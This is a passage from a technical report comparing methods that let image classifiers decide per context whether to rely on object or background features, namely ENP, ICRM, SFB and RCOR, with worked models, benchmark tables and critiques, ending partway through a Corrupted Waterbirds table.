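Five people labelled each scene, and they often disagreed. Roelofs and colleagues call the label "inherently subjective", since drivers differ in what they pay attention to. A road user counted as relevant if any of the five marked it. Of those that counted, 24% were marked by only one person. The rule makes sense if the aim is to find road users that are safe to delete, because missing a relevant one is worse than including an irrelevant one. For ENP, it means that the target model will sometimes rely on road users that four out of five people would ignore.

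Every labeller may leave some relevant road users unmarked. Roelofs and colleagues didn't expect labellers to follow chains of influence. In a queue of five cars, they expected labellers to mark only the car directly ahead, even if braking by the first car would eventually slow everyone behind it. Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, criticize the labels for missing such indirect effects, which they say are common in crowded scenes.

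They also object to labelling road users one at a time. In their simulations of pedestrians, removing any one of the irrelevant neighbours hardly changed a pedestrian's path, but removing more than two at once often did. This can happen when, for example, two people are blocking a car's path. Removing either one leaves the car blocked, so neither seems to matter on their own. ENP's annotations are sets of features, so they could record that the two people matter together, but an annotator who judges each person separately will miss this.

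The overfitting argument is that Group DRO already has trouble with large networks, and splitting the groups by context makes the smallest ones even smaller. If 5% of the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training data are blurred, the blurred group contains about three images, which a network can easily memorize.

Ghosal and colleagues add that a network trained end to end faces a circular problem. It has to recognize the context to learn when to use the background. But the only evidence of the context in the training data is that different features work in different contexts, and the network can use that evidence only after it has learned to use those features. ENP avoids the problem by training the feature predictor directly.

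This is a reason to expect slow or unreliable learning, but it doesn't prove that a network can't learn to switch features without annotations. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) suggests that ordinary image classifiers may already do some of this switching. For certain classes, evidence from the surroundings seems to be weak while the object is visible and to emerge when the object is covered. The paper doesn't rule out that this is a side effect of the artificial patches used to cover the object.

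### A model with two contexts

Ghosal and colleagues compare the methods in a model simple enough to solve by hand. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and there are two contexts, A and B. In general each feature is a list of numbers, but a single number is enough to show how the model works.

| Feature | Context A | Context B |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | y + noise of variance 1 | y + noise of variance 1 |
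| x₂ | y + noise of variance γ | −y + noise of variance 1/γ |
| x₃ | +1 + noise | −1 + noise |

The number γ is small. With γ = 0.25, the noise in x₂ has variance 0.25 in context A and 4 in context B. So x₁ is equally good evidence in both contexts, while x₂ is excellent evidence in A and points weakly in the wrong direction in B.

The feature x₃ indicates the context, much as the crossing does in the driving example. On its own, it gives no information about the label. In *The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features*, Turney calls such features "contextual", meaning that they are relevant only in combination with others. Under Ghosal and colleagues' definition, x₃ is spurious in both contexts because its exact value makes no difference once the context is fixed. A classifier that switches between features still needs x₃ to identify the context.

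Consider a linear classifier that adds up w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts +1 if the total is positive and −1 otherwise. It is right whenever the total has the same sign as y. In context A, the total multiplied by y has an average of w₁ + w₂ and a variance of w₁² + γw₂². In context B, x₂ counts against the label and is noisier, so the average is w₁ − w₂ and the variance is w₁² + w₂²/γ. The accuracies are therefore:

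accuracy in A = Φ[(w₁ + w₂) / √(w₁² + γw₂²)]

accuracy in B = Φ[(w₁ − w₂) / √(w₁² + w₂²/γ)]

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z.

**Using only x₁.** With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, both fractions equal 1, so the accuracy is Φ(1), or 84.1%, in A and B. Invariance training and conDRO reach this accuracy. Ghosal and colleagues restrict invariance training to x₁ because only x₁ behaves the same way in both contexts. Any positive weight on x₂ lowers the accuracy in B and any negative weight lowers it in A, so a linear classifier's worst-case accuracy is highest when it ignores x₂.

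**Ordinary training.** If nearly all the training data come from context A, ERM finds the best weights for A. The best weight for each feature is proportional to its average (for y = +1) divided by its variance, which gives 1 for x₁ and 1/0.25 = 4 for x₂. In A, the fraction is 5/√5 = 2.24 and the accuracy is 98.7%. In B, the fraction is −3/√65 = −0.37 and the accuracy is 35.5%, which is worse than guessing.

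**Perfect switching.** Suppose the classifier uses the same weights, 1 and 4, but always recognizes context B and sets x₂ to zero there. Its accuracy stays at 98.7% in A and is 84.1% in B, where it uses only x₁. This is ENP with a perfect feature predictor. The formula in Ghosal and colleagues' proof would give only 54.9% in B, because it removes the signal in x₂ but keeps the noise, while setting x₂ to zero removes both.

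With a separate classifier for each context, ICC also finds the weights 1 and 4 in A. In B, dividing the average of x₂ by its variance gives −0.25, so the weights are 1 and −0.25. The fraction is then 1.25/√1.25 = 1.12, and the accuracy is 86.8%.

| Method, with unlimited data | Context A | Context B | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only x₁ (invariance training, linear conDRO) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
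| ERM, nearly all data from A | 98.7% | 35.5% | 67.1% |
| ENP, context always recognized | 98.7% | 84.1% | 91.4% |
| ICC, context always recognized | 98.7% | 86.8% | 92.8% |

Perfect switching has the same worst-case accuracy as using only x₁. If the goal is to maximize worst-case accuracy, as Ghosal and colleagues propose, ENP has no advantage in this model. It does better only in context A and in the average over both contexts, which is also what they plot in their simulations. A developer who cares about both contexts would still clearly prefer ENP's 98.7% and 84.1% to 84.1% in each.

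The comparison is also unfair to conDRO. A linear classifier can't give x₂ one weight in context A and another in context B. ICC avoids this limit with two sets of weights and ENP with a mask, but conDRO has only one set of weights. A neural network could learn to combine x₂ with x₃, and Ghosal and colleagues accept that conDRO would reach their goal with unlimited data. Their case against it therefore depends on how it performs when data are limited.

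### Is the misleading feature really spurious?

ENP's annotations mark x₂ as spurious in context B, but x₂ still carries information there because it tends to have the opposite sign to the label. A classifier can therefore use it in reverse, which is how ICC gets 86.8% where ENP gets 84.1%. x₂ is reliable in context B by Ghosal and colleagues' definition, because the best predictor there gives it a weight of −0.25. They justify the annotation on the grounds that x₂ is a poor signal in B when γ is very small. This is approximately true, since using x₂ in reverse would add only about 0.1 points with γ = 0.01.

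Calling x₂ spurious is therefore a choice, and whether it is a good one depends on how long the reversed relationship will last. Suppose x₂ began to agree with the label in context B, with as much noise as before. The accuracy of the classifier that uses x₂ in reverse would fall from 86.8% to 74.9%, while that of the classifier that masks it would stay at 84.1%. Masking x₂ is thus 2.7 points less accurate than using it in reverse if the relationship holds, and 9.2 points more accurate if it flips.

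The formal goal can express this choice through its subpopulations. If context B contains one subpopulation where x₂ is reversed and another where it agrees with the label, then the classifier with the best worst-case performance ignores x₂, and the annotation is correct. But someone has to decide that the second subpopulation matters enough to include, possibly without having seen it in the data. Bell and Wang likewise conclude from their review that whether a correlation is called spurious usually depends on what the developer or user wants, and rarely on a property of the data.

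Using a feature in reverse can sometimes make a classifier much more accurate. In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, Eastwood and colleagues (2023) reused the coloured digits from the IRM experiment. In the test environment, colour indicates the wrong label 90% of the time. There are only two labels, so if the classifier can detect that colour is reversed, it can predict the opposite label and be right 90% of the time.

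Their method first trains a classifier that uses only the digit's shape. In the new environment, it uses this classifier's predictions as rough labels, learns from them what colour means there, and corrects for how often the rough labels are likely to be wrong. It then combines the two sources of evidence:

log-odds given both = log-odds given shape + log-odds given colour − log-odds before seeing either

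Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of one class's probability to the other's. The formula holds if shape and colour are independent once the label is known. Accuracy in the test environment was 88.1% with colour and 70.6% without it.

Masking would have lost those 17.5 points. But the method needs a batch of unlabelled images from the new environment, and colour has to mean the same thing throughout the batch. A self-driving car that passes from a traffic light to a crossing in a few seconds can't collect a batch for each, so a mask based on the current scene is more practical there.

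### Learning from both contexts at once

ICC's advantage in context B assumes unlimited data. With limited data, its classifier for B learns only from examples in B, even though x₁ works the same way in A. ENP trains one target model on all the data, so what it learns about x₁ in A, the common context, should carry over to B, the rare one.

Ghosal and colleagues express this as a bound on the gap between training loss and true loss in context B. If there are n training examples and a share p of them come from A, the bounds shrink at these rates:

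- ICC: 1/√(n(1 − p))
- ENP: 1/√n

If 95% of 10,000 examples come from context A, ICC has only 500 examples for context B, and its bound is about 4.5 times as large as ENP's.

The intuition is sound, but the proof has a gap. A bound based on all n examples limits the average loss over both contexts, and in this example 95% of that average comes from A, so the target model could do badly in B without raising the average much. The bounds also assume perfect annotations. Because they are upper limits, they don't show that ICC actually does 4.5 times worse.

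Simulations provide more direct support. Ghosal and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 100 examples and found that ENP was nearly as accurate as it would be with unlimited data. ICC did poorly because it couldn't share what it learned about x₁, and conDRO overfitted by memorizing noise in the few examples from context B. The researchers saw the same kind of problem in a small neural network, even though it could have learned to switch.

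Zuo and Wang tested a similar trade-off in 2026. Their method also shares its weights and only chooses which features to use, although it makes one choice for a whole environment, such as a day or a state, where ENP makes one for each input. They compared it with a predictor that adjusts every weight to the environment. (Lower errors are better.)

| Simulated setting | Choosing features only | Adjusting every weight |
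|---|---|---|
| No irrelevant features | 2.11 | 1.81 |
| Eight irrelevant features | 2.15 | 3.02 |
| No disturbances in the training data | 2.42 | 3.45 |

Adjusting every weight worked better than choosing features when there were few features and the training environments covered the test conditions. Choosing features worked better when many features needed no adjustment, or when the test conditions were more extreme than those in training. On real data from a bike-rental scheme, with only four weather features, adjusting every weight had an error of 30.4, compared with 33.8 for choosing features and 35.1 for ordinary least squares, which gave the four features the same weights every day. A method that looked for features with a stable relationship to rentals found none, so it predicted a constant and had an error of 47.4.

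So ENP's sharing should help most when inputs are high-dimensional and some contexts are rare, as is often the case with photographs and driving scenes. When there are few features and plenty of data from each context, an approach closer to ICC may be better.

### When the context is hard to recognize

ENP's accuracy also depends on its feature predictor. In the two-context model, the feature predictor has to tell A from B using x₃, and it makes more mistakes as the noise in x₃ grows. If it mistakes A for B, the target model loses a useful feature and its accuracy drops from 98.7% to 84.1%. If it mistakes B for A, the target model uses a misleading feature and its accuracy drops from 84.1% to 35.5%.

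| Context recognized | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 98.7% | 84.1% | 91.4% |
| 95% | 98.0% | 81.7% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 96.5% | 76.8% | 86.7% |
| 50% | 91.4% | 59.8% | 75.6% |

Using only x₁ gives 84.1% in both contexts, so ENP has the better average as long as it recognizes the context more than about 77% of the time. In the worst case, any mistake about the context makes ENP worse than using only x₁. The guarantee that Ghosal and colleagues prove is weaker, because they count every misjudged context as a wrong answer and, in B, keep the noise in x₂. If the feature predictor is right 85% of the time, they guarantee only 83.9% in A and about 46.7% in B, both below the 84.1% from x₁ alone. With a mask that also removes the noise, the same reasoning would guarantee about 71.5% in B.

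They argue that recognizing the context is often much easier than the main task. That is plausible for blur, where their feature predictor was almost perfect, but in the driving data the predictor levelled off at about 85%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the table, because it measures judgments about individual road users, whose labels are disputed. Still, it suggests that more annotation alone won't always solve the problem.

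Part of the damage occurs because ENP's feature predictor outputs a set, so a feature is either included or excluded, even if the evidence about the context is almost evenly balanced. A classifier could instead give x₂ a smaller weight when the context is uncertain.

ENP also cannot help when two contexts look the same. Zuo and Wang show this with their example, in which the feature X stands in for C₁, a hidden cause of Y. If C₁ becomes more variable, X varies more and becomes more useful, because more of its variation comes from C₁. If X only picks up extra noise, it varies more in exactly the same way but becomes less useful. The observed features have identical distributions in the two cases, so no rule based only on those features can make the right choice in both. Annotators who know how the data arose may be able to tell such cases apart in the training data, but the feature predictor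 has access only to the input.

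## The view that a classifier can work out the context for itself

ENP needs people to mark the reliable features in at least some training examples. Researchers have tried two ways to avoid this annotation. In the first, the classifier uses unlabelled inputs from one environment to infer how that environment differs from others. In the second, it handles each image separately, makes one prediction from the object and another from the whole picture, and in effect keeps the more confident one.

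### Learning from earlier examples

Handwriting shows why unlabelled inputs can help. A vertical stroke might be a one, a small L or a capital I, and the stroke alone may not be enough to tell which. A page of the same person's writing might be enough, because some people always add a flag to their ones.

Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, built a training method around this idea, called *in-context risk minimization* (ICRM). They were inspired by large language models, which can often infer a task from the text that precedes it. Given a list of countries with their capitals and then one more country, a good model will supply the missing capital. Gupta and colleagues use "context" to mean the unlabelled examples that have already arrived from an environment. This report calls these *earlier examples* because it uses "context" in a different sense.

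Training repeats four steps:

1. Pick a training environment at random, such as one writer.
2. Draw t examples from it at random and arrange them in a sequence.
3. Predict the label of each example from its image and the images before it.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the total loss over the sequence.

If h is the network, the total loss is:

loss of h(x₁) on y₁ + loss of h(x₂; x₁) on y₂ + … + loss of h(x_t; x₁, …, x_{t−1}) on y_t

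The network never receives the labels of earlier examples as input, because those labels won't be available in a new environment. An ordinary image network turns each image into features. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, then combines the features of the current image with those of the earlier ones. The weights stay fixed after training. The network labels a new writer's images one by one, adding each image to the earlier examples it uses for the next.

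The first image in a sequence has no predecessors, so the network also learns to predict without them. Gupta and colleagues prove that, without earlier images, an ideal ICRM network would make the same predictions as an ideal ERM network. As examples from an environment accumulate, the ICRM network's loss approaches that of the best predictor for that environment, which they call "zooming in". ICRM improves on ERM only if the environment carries information about the label that the image lacks. The proof also assumes that the earlier examples eventually reveal everything about the environment that matters for the current image, which may be hard to achieve in practice.

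These results cover environments from the training data. For new environments, Gupta and colleagues analyse a model where the features of each class form a bell-shaped cluster. Unlabelled examples can reveal the two clusters but not which label belongs to which, so an algorithm can only assign the labels by comparing the new pair of clusters with the pairs from training. If the new environment is closer to some training environment than to any training environment with its labels swapped, the algorithm assigns the labels correctly. Otherwise it can swap them. Gupta and colleagues prove that a suitable algorithm exists, but not that training with ICRM finds it.

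ICRM also has the limit that Zuo and Wang identified. It cannot distinguish two environments that produce identical inputs but need different predictors, however many unlabelled examples it is given.

### How extra information can make a relationship stable

ICRM may seem to be the opposite of invariance training, since it adapts to each environment. Gupta and colleagues argue that adding information about the environment can instead reveal a stable relationship that was hidden before. They use this equation:

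y = αx₁ + βμ₂ + noise

Here μ₂ is the average of a second feature, x₂, in the environment. For example, suppose the price of a house (y) depends on its size compared with others in the town (x₁) and on the town's average income (μ₂). The data include each owner's income (x₂) but not the average.

Removing features doesn't help here. Even when houses are the same size and their owners earn the same, prices differ between towns by an amount that depends on μ₂. ERM therefore uses the owner's income as a rough substitute for the town's average. But richer owners also tend to have bigger houses, so this substitution distorts the weight that ERM gives to size.

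Suppose α and β are both 1, all the variances are 1, and the covariance between size and the owner's income within a town is 0.5. Gupta and colleagues' formula then gives ERM's prediction as 0.71x₁ + 0.57x₂. Its mean squared error, beyond the unavoidable noise, is 0.43. If the variance of house size, x₁, rises from 1 to 10, this error rises to 1.16. A predictor that knows the town's average can use x₁ + μ₂, which has no error beyond the noise in either case.

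The relationship between price and size was stable only when average income was included. With ICRM, the network could estimate that average from the earlier examples. The calculation uses the averages directly, so it shows what the network could gain from them but not that it would learn to estimate them.

### Where ICRM gained, and why

Gupta and colleagues compared ICRM with ERM and two methods that also use unlabelled examples from the new environment. *Adaptive risk minimization* (ARM) gives the classifier the current image and an average of the earlier examples. They argue that an average can lose important details. For example, they show that when the right prediction depends on what share of the earlier values exceed the current one, a summary of this kind has to grow with the number of examples to preserve that information, whereas a transformer can compare the current value with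 each earlier value directly.

When a batch arrives from a new environment, *Test entropy minimization* (TENT) adjusts the trained network for a few steps to make its predictions on that batch more confident. The method needs no labels and no change to training, but it can also make wrong predictions more confident.

The most direct test of whether a classifier can infer the environment is FEMNIST, which contains handwritten digits and letters in 62 classes. Each writer is an environment, and Gupta and colleagues trained on 262 writers and tested on 35 others. In Rotated MNIST, the environments are the angles of rotation of the digits. In Camelyon17, they are hospitals, and the task is to find tumours in images of tissue. Tiny ImageNet-C and CIFAR10-C contain photographs with artificial distortions, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions of objects. The table gives accuracy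 in the worst test environment, where ARM and TENT use 100 earlier examples.

| Dataset | ERM | ARM | TENT | ICRM, no earlier examples | ICRM, 100 earlier examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 59.0% | 58.8% | 67.2% | 59.8% | 70.6% |
| Rotated MNIST | 80.8% | 87.9% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 88.8% |
| Camelyon17 | 68.6% | 59.7% | 89.4% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | 9.5% | 8.2% | 1.6% | 18.8% | 19.4% |
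| ImageNet-R | 48.0% | 47.4% | 9.1% | 45.4% | 50.6% |
| CIFAR10-C | 39.8% | 39.4% | 52.6% | 54.6% | 55.9% |

On FEMNIST, the gain comes from the earlier examples. Without them, ICRM is about as accurate as ERM, but with just 25 it reaches 69.3% for the worst writer. Gupta and colleagues also trained a version on sequences that mixed different writers. It reached only 62.9% with 100 examples, so the training sequences need to come from a single writer. Adding the labels of the earlier examples raised accuracy from 70.6% to 74.9%, a modest improvement given how much information labels add.

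On Camelyon17 and Tiny ImageNet-C, where ICRM's results look even better, almost all of the gain is there before the network has received any earlier examples. Adding examples slightly lowers accuracy on Camelyon17, from 92.0% to 90.8%. Mixing the environments during training makes no difference on either dataset. These gains don't come from identifying the environment, so they are not evidence of switching.

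Gupta and colleagues suggest that training on sequences teaches the network better features. The transformer alone doesn't explain the gain, since the same architecture trained without earlier examples scored 50.1% on Camelyon17 and 8.3% on Tiny ImageNet-C. But the ERM baseline on Camelyon17 is imprecise, with a standard error of 7.8 points over three runs. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, also from 2023, reports that all the methods it compared on Camelyon17 performed similarly once properly tuned.

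Another comparison suggests that Camelyon17 may not require a choice between features. Many image networks rescale their internal signals using averages from the training data. Replacing these with averages from 100 images from the new hospital raises accuracy from 67.5% to 89.9% without changing the network's weights. On Tiny ImageNet-C, the same replacement lowers average accuracy from 31.7% to 2.1%. TENT falls to the same level there, so its failure probably has more to do with these averages than with overconfidence.

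The published version of the study (Gupta et al., 2024) keeps the main scores and adds ImageNet-R, CIFAR10-C and several more baselines. On ImageNet-R, ICRM leads ERM by 2.6 points, with standard errors of 1.3 and 1.0, so the lead could be due to chance. On CIFAR10-C, ICRM's lead over ERM is more than twice its lead over Mixup, a simple method that trains on blends of images and scores 53.9%.

The published version also states that the benchmarks don't cover shifts in correlations, which it leaves to future work. In FEMNIST, a new writer forms letters differently, but none of the benchmarks contains a feature like the background in Waterbirds, which usually matches the label in training but not at test time. Gupta and colleagues warn that a network trained this way might even rely on harmful spurious correlations that predict well in a particular environment. The FEMNIST results therefore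 show that a network can adapt to an environment without annotations, but not that it will stop relying on a feature that has become misleading.

### Reusing a feature whose meaning has changed

ICRM learns from its training data how environments differ from one another. If colour agrees with the label in all the training environments, the network has no examples of what to do when that relationship reverses. Stable Feature Boosting (SFB), the method that Eastwood and colleagues used on the coloured digits, avoids this problem by relearning what colour means from the rough labels of a shape-based classifier.

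It may seem odd that rough labels can teach a classifier something more accurate than themselves. The trick is to correct for how often they are wrong. For the digits, where the classes are 0–4 and 5–9, the correction is:

true share of 5–9 among red digits = (rough share + accuracy on 0–4 − 1) / (accuracy on 0–4 + accuracy on 5–9 − 1)

Suppose the rough labels are right for 75% of the digits in each class, and 30% of the red digits get the rough label 5–9. The true share of red digits that are 5–9 is then (0.30 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.75 − 1), which is 10%. Predicting 0–4 for every red digit is therefore right 90% of the time, even though the rough labels used to calculate this are only 75% accurate.

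Eastwood and colleagues prove that, with enough unlabelled data, this procedure leads to the best possible use of both features under three conditions:

- The link between the stable feature and the label is the same in every environment.
- The stable feature carries at least some information about the label in the new environment.
- Among examples with the same label, the stable and unstable features are independent.

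A weak stable feature is enough in principle, but it makes the correction's denominator small, so the method needs more data to avoid large errors. The third condition is harder to check. It would fail if, for example, people with untidy handwriting also preferred red ink, because the mistakes in the rough labels would then depend on colour.

To separate the two kinds of feature during training, SFB minimizes the loss of the stable classifier plus the loss of the combined one, with a penalty for instability (taken from IRM) and another for dependence between the features. It then adjusts the stable classifier so that its confidence matches its accuracy. Both steps rely on IRM or a similar method finding the stable features, which it often fails to do.

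If those steps succeed, the feature that decides SFB's prediction can also change from image to image within an environment, because SFB adds the log-odds from the two features and a strong signal outweighs a weak one. Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and the background favours a waterbird with 90% confidence. If the bird is clear and its shape favours a landbird with 99% confidence, the combined prediction is a landbird, with 92% confidence. If the bird is blurred and its shape favours a landbird with only 60% confidence, the combined prediction is a waterbird, with 86% confidence. The background has the same weight in both cases, but it decides the prediction only when the bird is blurred.

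On a small artificial dataset that satisfied the conditions, SFB reached 89.2% and IRM reached 74.9%. On another that violated the independence condition, SFB still reached 88.6%, compared with 69.6% for IRM. Eastwood and colleagues can't fully explain this, but suggest that the condition was only weakly violated in the test environment or that a weaker condition is enough.

They also tested SFB on PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, by training on three styles and testing on the fourth. Adapting to the new style raised accuracy by 2.1 to 2.9 points compared with the same classifier without adaptation. Results varied by 0.6 to 2.3 points from run to run, so the gains are small but consistent. They are much smaller than the 17.5 points that colour added on the digits, where the experimenters had built in an unstable feature that was more informative than the stable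 one.

*Beyond Invariance* (2022) takes another approach to the same problem, called *test-time label-shift adaptation*. It treats each combination of label and spurious feature as a class of its own, such as the four groups in Waterbirds. It assumes that images within a group look the same in every environment and that only the sizes of the groups change. A network learns to predict the group, the method estimates the new group sizes from unlabelled images, and then it adjusts the predictions:

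new probability of a group ∝ old probability × (new share of the group / old share of the group)

In the Waterbirds training data, 73.0% of the images are landbirds on land and 1.2% are waterbirds on land. If all four groups are equally common in a new environment, the adjustment multiplies the probability of a landbird on land by about a third and that of a waterbird on land by about 21. If the network first gave an image a 90% probability of being a landbird on land and a 10% probability of being a waterbird on land, the adjusted probability of a waterbird is about 87%.

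When the groups are equal in size, the background gives no information about the label, so ignoring the background is a special case of this method. In an environment where waterbirds usually appear on water, the same formula uses the background. But the method needs training examples labelled with the spurious feature, and Eastwood and colleagues object that such labels are rarely available. The method also cannot help if the images within a group change, for instance because a new camera makes every bird blurry.

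### When earlier examples can't help

The methods so far need a batch or stream of inputs from one environment, which is worth collecting only for some tasks. Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, prove that earlier examples can improve predictions only if both of these hold:

- The earlier examples reveal something about the environment that the current input doesn't.
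- The environment reveals something about the label that the current input doesn't.

They give the example of different brands of medical scanner. Knowing the brand may help with a diagnosis, but if the edge of every scan shows the brand, other scans from the same machine add nothing.

Developers can check both conditions by training a few ordinary models. They can check the first by comparing how well a network identifies the environment from one input and from several, and the second by testing whether giving a classifier the environment makes it more accurate. On PACS, Müller and colleagues found that a network could identify the style almost perfectly from a single image. On OfficeHome, a collection of pictures of household and office objects, networks identified the source better from several images than from one, but giving a classifier the source didn't help it classify the objects.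 Networks that were given earlier examples had no advantage on either dataset.

The first condition also explains why ICRM is unsuitable for the blurred bird photographs, where the blur is visible in each image, and why a set of images can help with the coloured digits.

Müller and colleagues used a set of digits to decide which of two classifiers to trust. One relied on colour and the other used only shape. The researchers assumed that the shape classifier was already available. They trained a network to summarize sets of images and measured how far each new summary was from the nearest ones in the training data. They used the colour classifier when this distance was small and the shape classifier when it was large.

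| Method | Familiar environments | Reversed colours |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that relies on colour | 84.6% | 10.2% |
| Classifier that uses only shape | 72.8% | 73.1% |
| Choice based on a set of images | 84.1% | 73.1% |
| Choice based on a single image | 84.0% | 14.0% |

This is switching between environments, and it needs no feature annotations. But the rule discards colour in any unfamiliar environment, even one where colour still works, and it can't use colour in reverse as SFB does.

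A method that can detect a new environment may still predict poorly in it. Müller and colleagues trained a network on bike-rental data from every season except winter. The network could identify winter perfectly from a set of inputs, but its prediction error rose from 2.09 to 5.7. The error of a network without earlier examples rose from 2.21 to 6.08. In such cases the developer has no better classifier to switch to, so the detector is useful as a warning.

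### Choosing between the object and the whole image

If the context shows in the image itself, a classifier can make its choice without a batch. The method that Janouskova and colleagues proposed in 2025, *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (RCOR), does this with an existing classifier and an object detector, and doesn't have to train either of them. It works in three stages:

1. The detector draws boxes around possible objects. It gives each box an "objectness" score, w, for how much it looks like a complete object of any kind.
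2. The classifier labels the contents of each box, and separately labels the whole image. Each label comes with a confidence, p.
3. RCOR picks the box with the highest w × p and compares its label with the label for the whole image.

The last comparison follows a simple rule, where w₁ is the highest objectness score in the image:

use the label from the box if w_box × p_box > w₁ × p_whole; otherwise use the label for the whole image

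For example, suppose one box has an objectness of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.6, and another has 0.5 and 0.9. The products are 0.48 and 0.45, so RCOR picks the first box. If the classifier is 70% confident about the whole image, the whole image scores 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and wins. If the object were clearer and the first box had a confidence of 0.9, the box would win with 0.72.

When the chosen box is also the one with the highest objectness, as it is here, the objectness scores cancel out and RCOR keeps the more confident prediction. It relies on the classifier to be less confident about a blurred object or a whole image whose background doesn't fit, and never checks for blur or an atypical background itself.

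Janouskova and colleagues tested RCOR with ConvNeXt, an image network trained on ImageNet, and with SigLIP2. Their test datasets included Hard ImageNet, a part of ImageNet where objects and backgrounds are strongly correlated, and two datasets useful for comparing helpful and misleading backgrounds.

CounterAnimal has photographs of animals on "common" and "rare" backgrounds. CLIP, an older model that matches images with text, does well on the common backgrounds and much worse on the rare ones. FungiTastic has photographs of fungi, many of which are hard to tell apart but grow in particular surroundings. The background is naturally helpful here, since the soil and the nearby plants or fungi are evidence of the species.

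| Dataset | ConvNeXt, whole image | ConvNeXt, object only | ConvNeXt, RCOR | SigLIP2, whole image | SigLIP2, object only | SigLIP2, RCOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.2% | 83.4% | 82.1% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
| Hard ImageNet | 81.3% | 76.4% | 81.3% | 74.4% | 57.3% | 73.1% |
| CounterAnimal, common | 87.3% | 89.2% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 91.0% | 92.6% |
| CounterAnimal, rare | 71.6% | 77.6% | 77.7% | 82.4% | 83.0% | 84.3% |
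| ImageNet-A | 10.4% | 30.0% | 25.6% | 60.9% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| FungiTastic | 47.6% | 45.0% | 48.2% | – | – | – |

(For FungiTastic, ConvNeXt had further training on fungi, and the score is the average of the accuracies for each species.)

The results for SigLIP2 on ImageNet and ImageNet-A are the most encouraging. On both, RCOR does better than always using the object or always using the whole image. It avoids the loss that cropping causes on ImageNet and gains 4.9 points on ImageNet-A. The pattern is the same on CounterAnimal, but the differences are smaller. On FungiTastic, cropping lowers the score, while RCOR scores 0.6 points higher than the whole image. Janouskova and colleagues also replaced SigLIP2 with BioCLIP, a model for biological images, on FungiTastic. BioCLIP's score fell from 18.6% with the whole image to 13.6% with only the object, and RCOR again did slightly better than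 the whole image.

Switching would be expected to improve on both fixed choices, but a gain doesn't prove that switching caused it. Combining two predictions usually improves accuracy, even when neither has anything to do with backgrounds, because the two make different mistakes. Janouskova and colleagues acknowledge that this effect, known as *ensembling*, accounts for part of the improvement on ordinary images. One could separate the two explanations by combining predictions from two different crops that both include the background and measuring how much of the gain remains.

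Image classifiers are often tested on the central part of a picture, but Janouskova and colleagues left out this cropping in their whole-image baseline for ConvNeXt. Restoring it, without any object detection, raised accuracy on ImageNet to 82.9%, which reduces RCOR's gain from 1.0 to 0.5 points. On the rare backgrounds of CounterAnimal, the central crop alone scored 76.7%, only a point below RCOR, so much of RCOR's gain there may come from enlarging the animal. On ImageNet-A, the central crop scored only 13.8%, so finding the object clearly matters there.

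### When the confidence rule fails

RCOR can't use the object well if the detector fails to find it. ImageNet pictures often contain several objects, and the labelled one isn't always the most prominent. The problem is worst on Hard ImageNet, where SigLIP2's accuracy drops by 17 points when it receives only the object, and RCOR recovers most but not all of the loss. When Janouskova and colleagues repeated the test and gave the detector the correct label, RCOR did better than using the whole image. This test favours RCOR, because the label lets the detector pick out the right object among several, which is part of the task.

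A more basic problem is that a classifier can be confidently wrong. On the easy version of Spawrious, RCOR's 91.9% with ResNet-50 fell short of the 96.4% for the object alone, and the gap was much larger with ConvNeXt:

| Input | Accuracy on Spawrious, ConvNeXt |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 37.9% |
| Object only | 94.3% |
| RCOR | 83.0% |

The network for whole images had learned to associate breeds with backgrounds, so an unfamiliar pairing didn't necessarily make it less confident. RCOR still chose correctly most of the time, but it lost 11 points by sometimes relying on the background. The loss on Waterbirds was much smaller. Worst-group accuracy was 88.5% with the whole image, 92.1% with the object and 91.4% with RCOR, which needed no group labels.

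ConvNeXt's result on ImageNet-A has a similar explanation. Its whole-image predictions are right only 10.4% of the time, but their confidence is high enough to pull RCOR 4.4 points below the object-only score. Making confidence match accuracy on familiar images wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the two can stop matching when the backgrounds change.

A developer could also shift the balance between the two predictions. Janouskova and colleagues did this for FungiTastic by replacing the factor w₁ in the rule with 1, which favours the whole image. They chose that value using held-out images of fungi. For Spawrious, the developer would want to favour the object, but held-out images from the training data wouldn't show this, because the backgrounds are still helpful there. Janouskova and colleagues found that validation accuracy on Spawrious was so close to perfect that it couldn't be used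 to distinguish networks that relied heavily on backgrounds from those that didn't. RCOR can choose between the object and the background for each image, but it can't learn from a single image how far to trust backgrounds in a new environment. That would take at least a batch of images from the new environment, as in SFB, or someone who knows where the classifier will be used.

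## What happened when a benchmark required switching

Janouskova and colleagues tested RCOR on some datasets with helpful backgrounds and others with misleading ones. In 2023, Ghosal and colleagues had combined both in one benchmark, *Corrupted Waterbirds*. To do well on it, a classifier has to use the background for some birds and ignore it for others.

### How Corrupted Waterbirds works

Ghosal and colleagues built their dataset the same way as Waterbirds, except that they damaged 5% of the bird photographs. They applied a random crop corresponding to 30% of the image and a heavy blur to each damaged bird. The background still usually matches the bird in the training data, but the two are uncorrelated in the validation and test sets. Every classifier started as a ResNet-50 network pretrained on ImageNet, and all of its weights could change during further training.

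Two labels, two backgrounds and two contexts make eight groups. The score excludes the two groups of blurred birds on mismatched backgrounds and is the lowest accuracy among the remaining six.

The table shows how three idealized classifiers would do, counting a random guess as 50%. The group sizes are estimates that assume the standard Waterbirds training set with 5% of each group blurred.

| Group | Training images | Uses only the background | Uses only the bird | Switches |
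|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear landbird on land | 3,323 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
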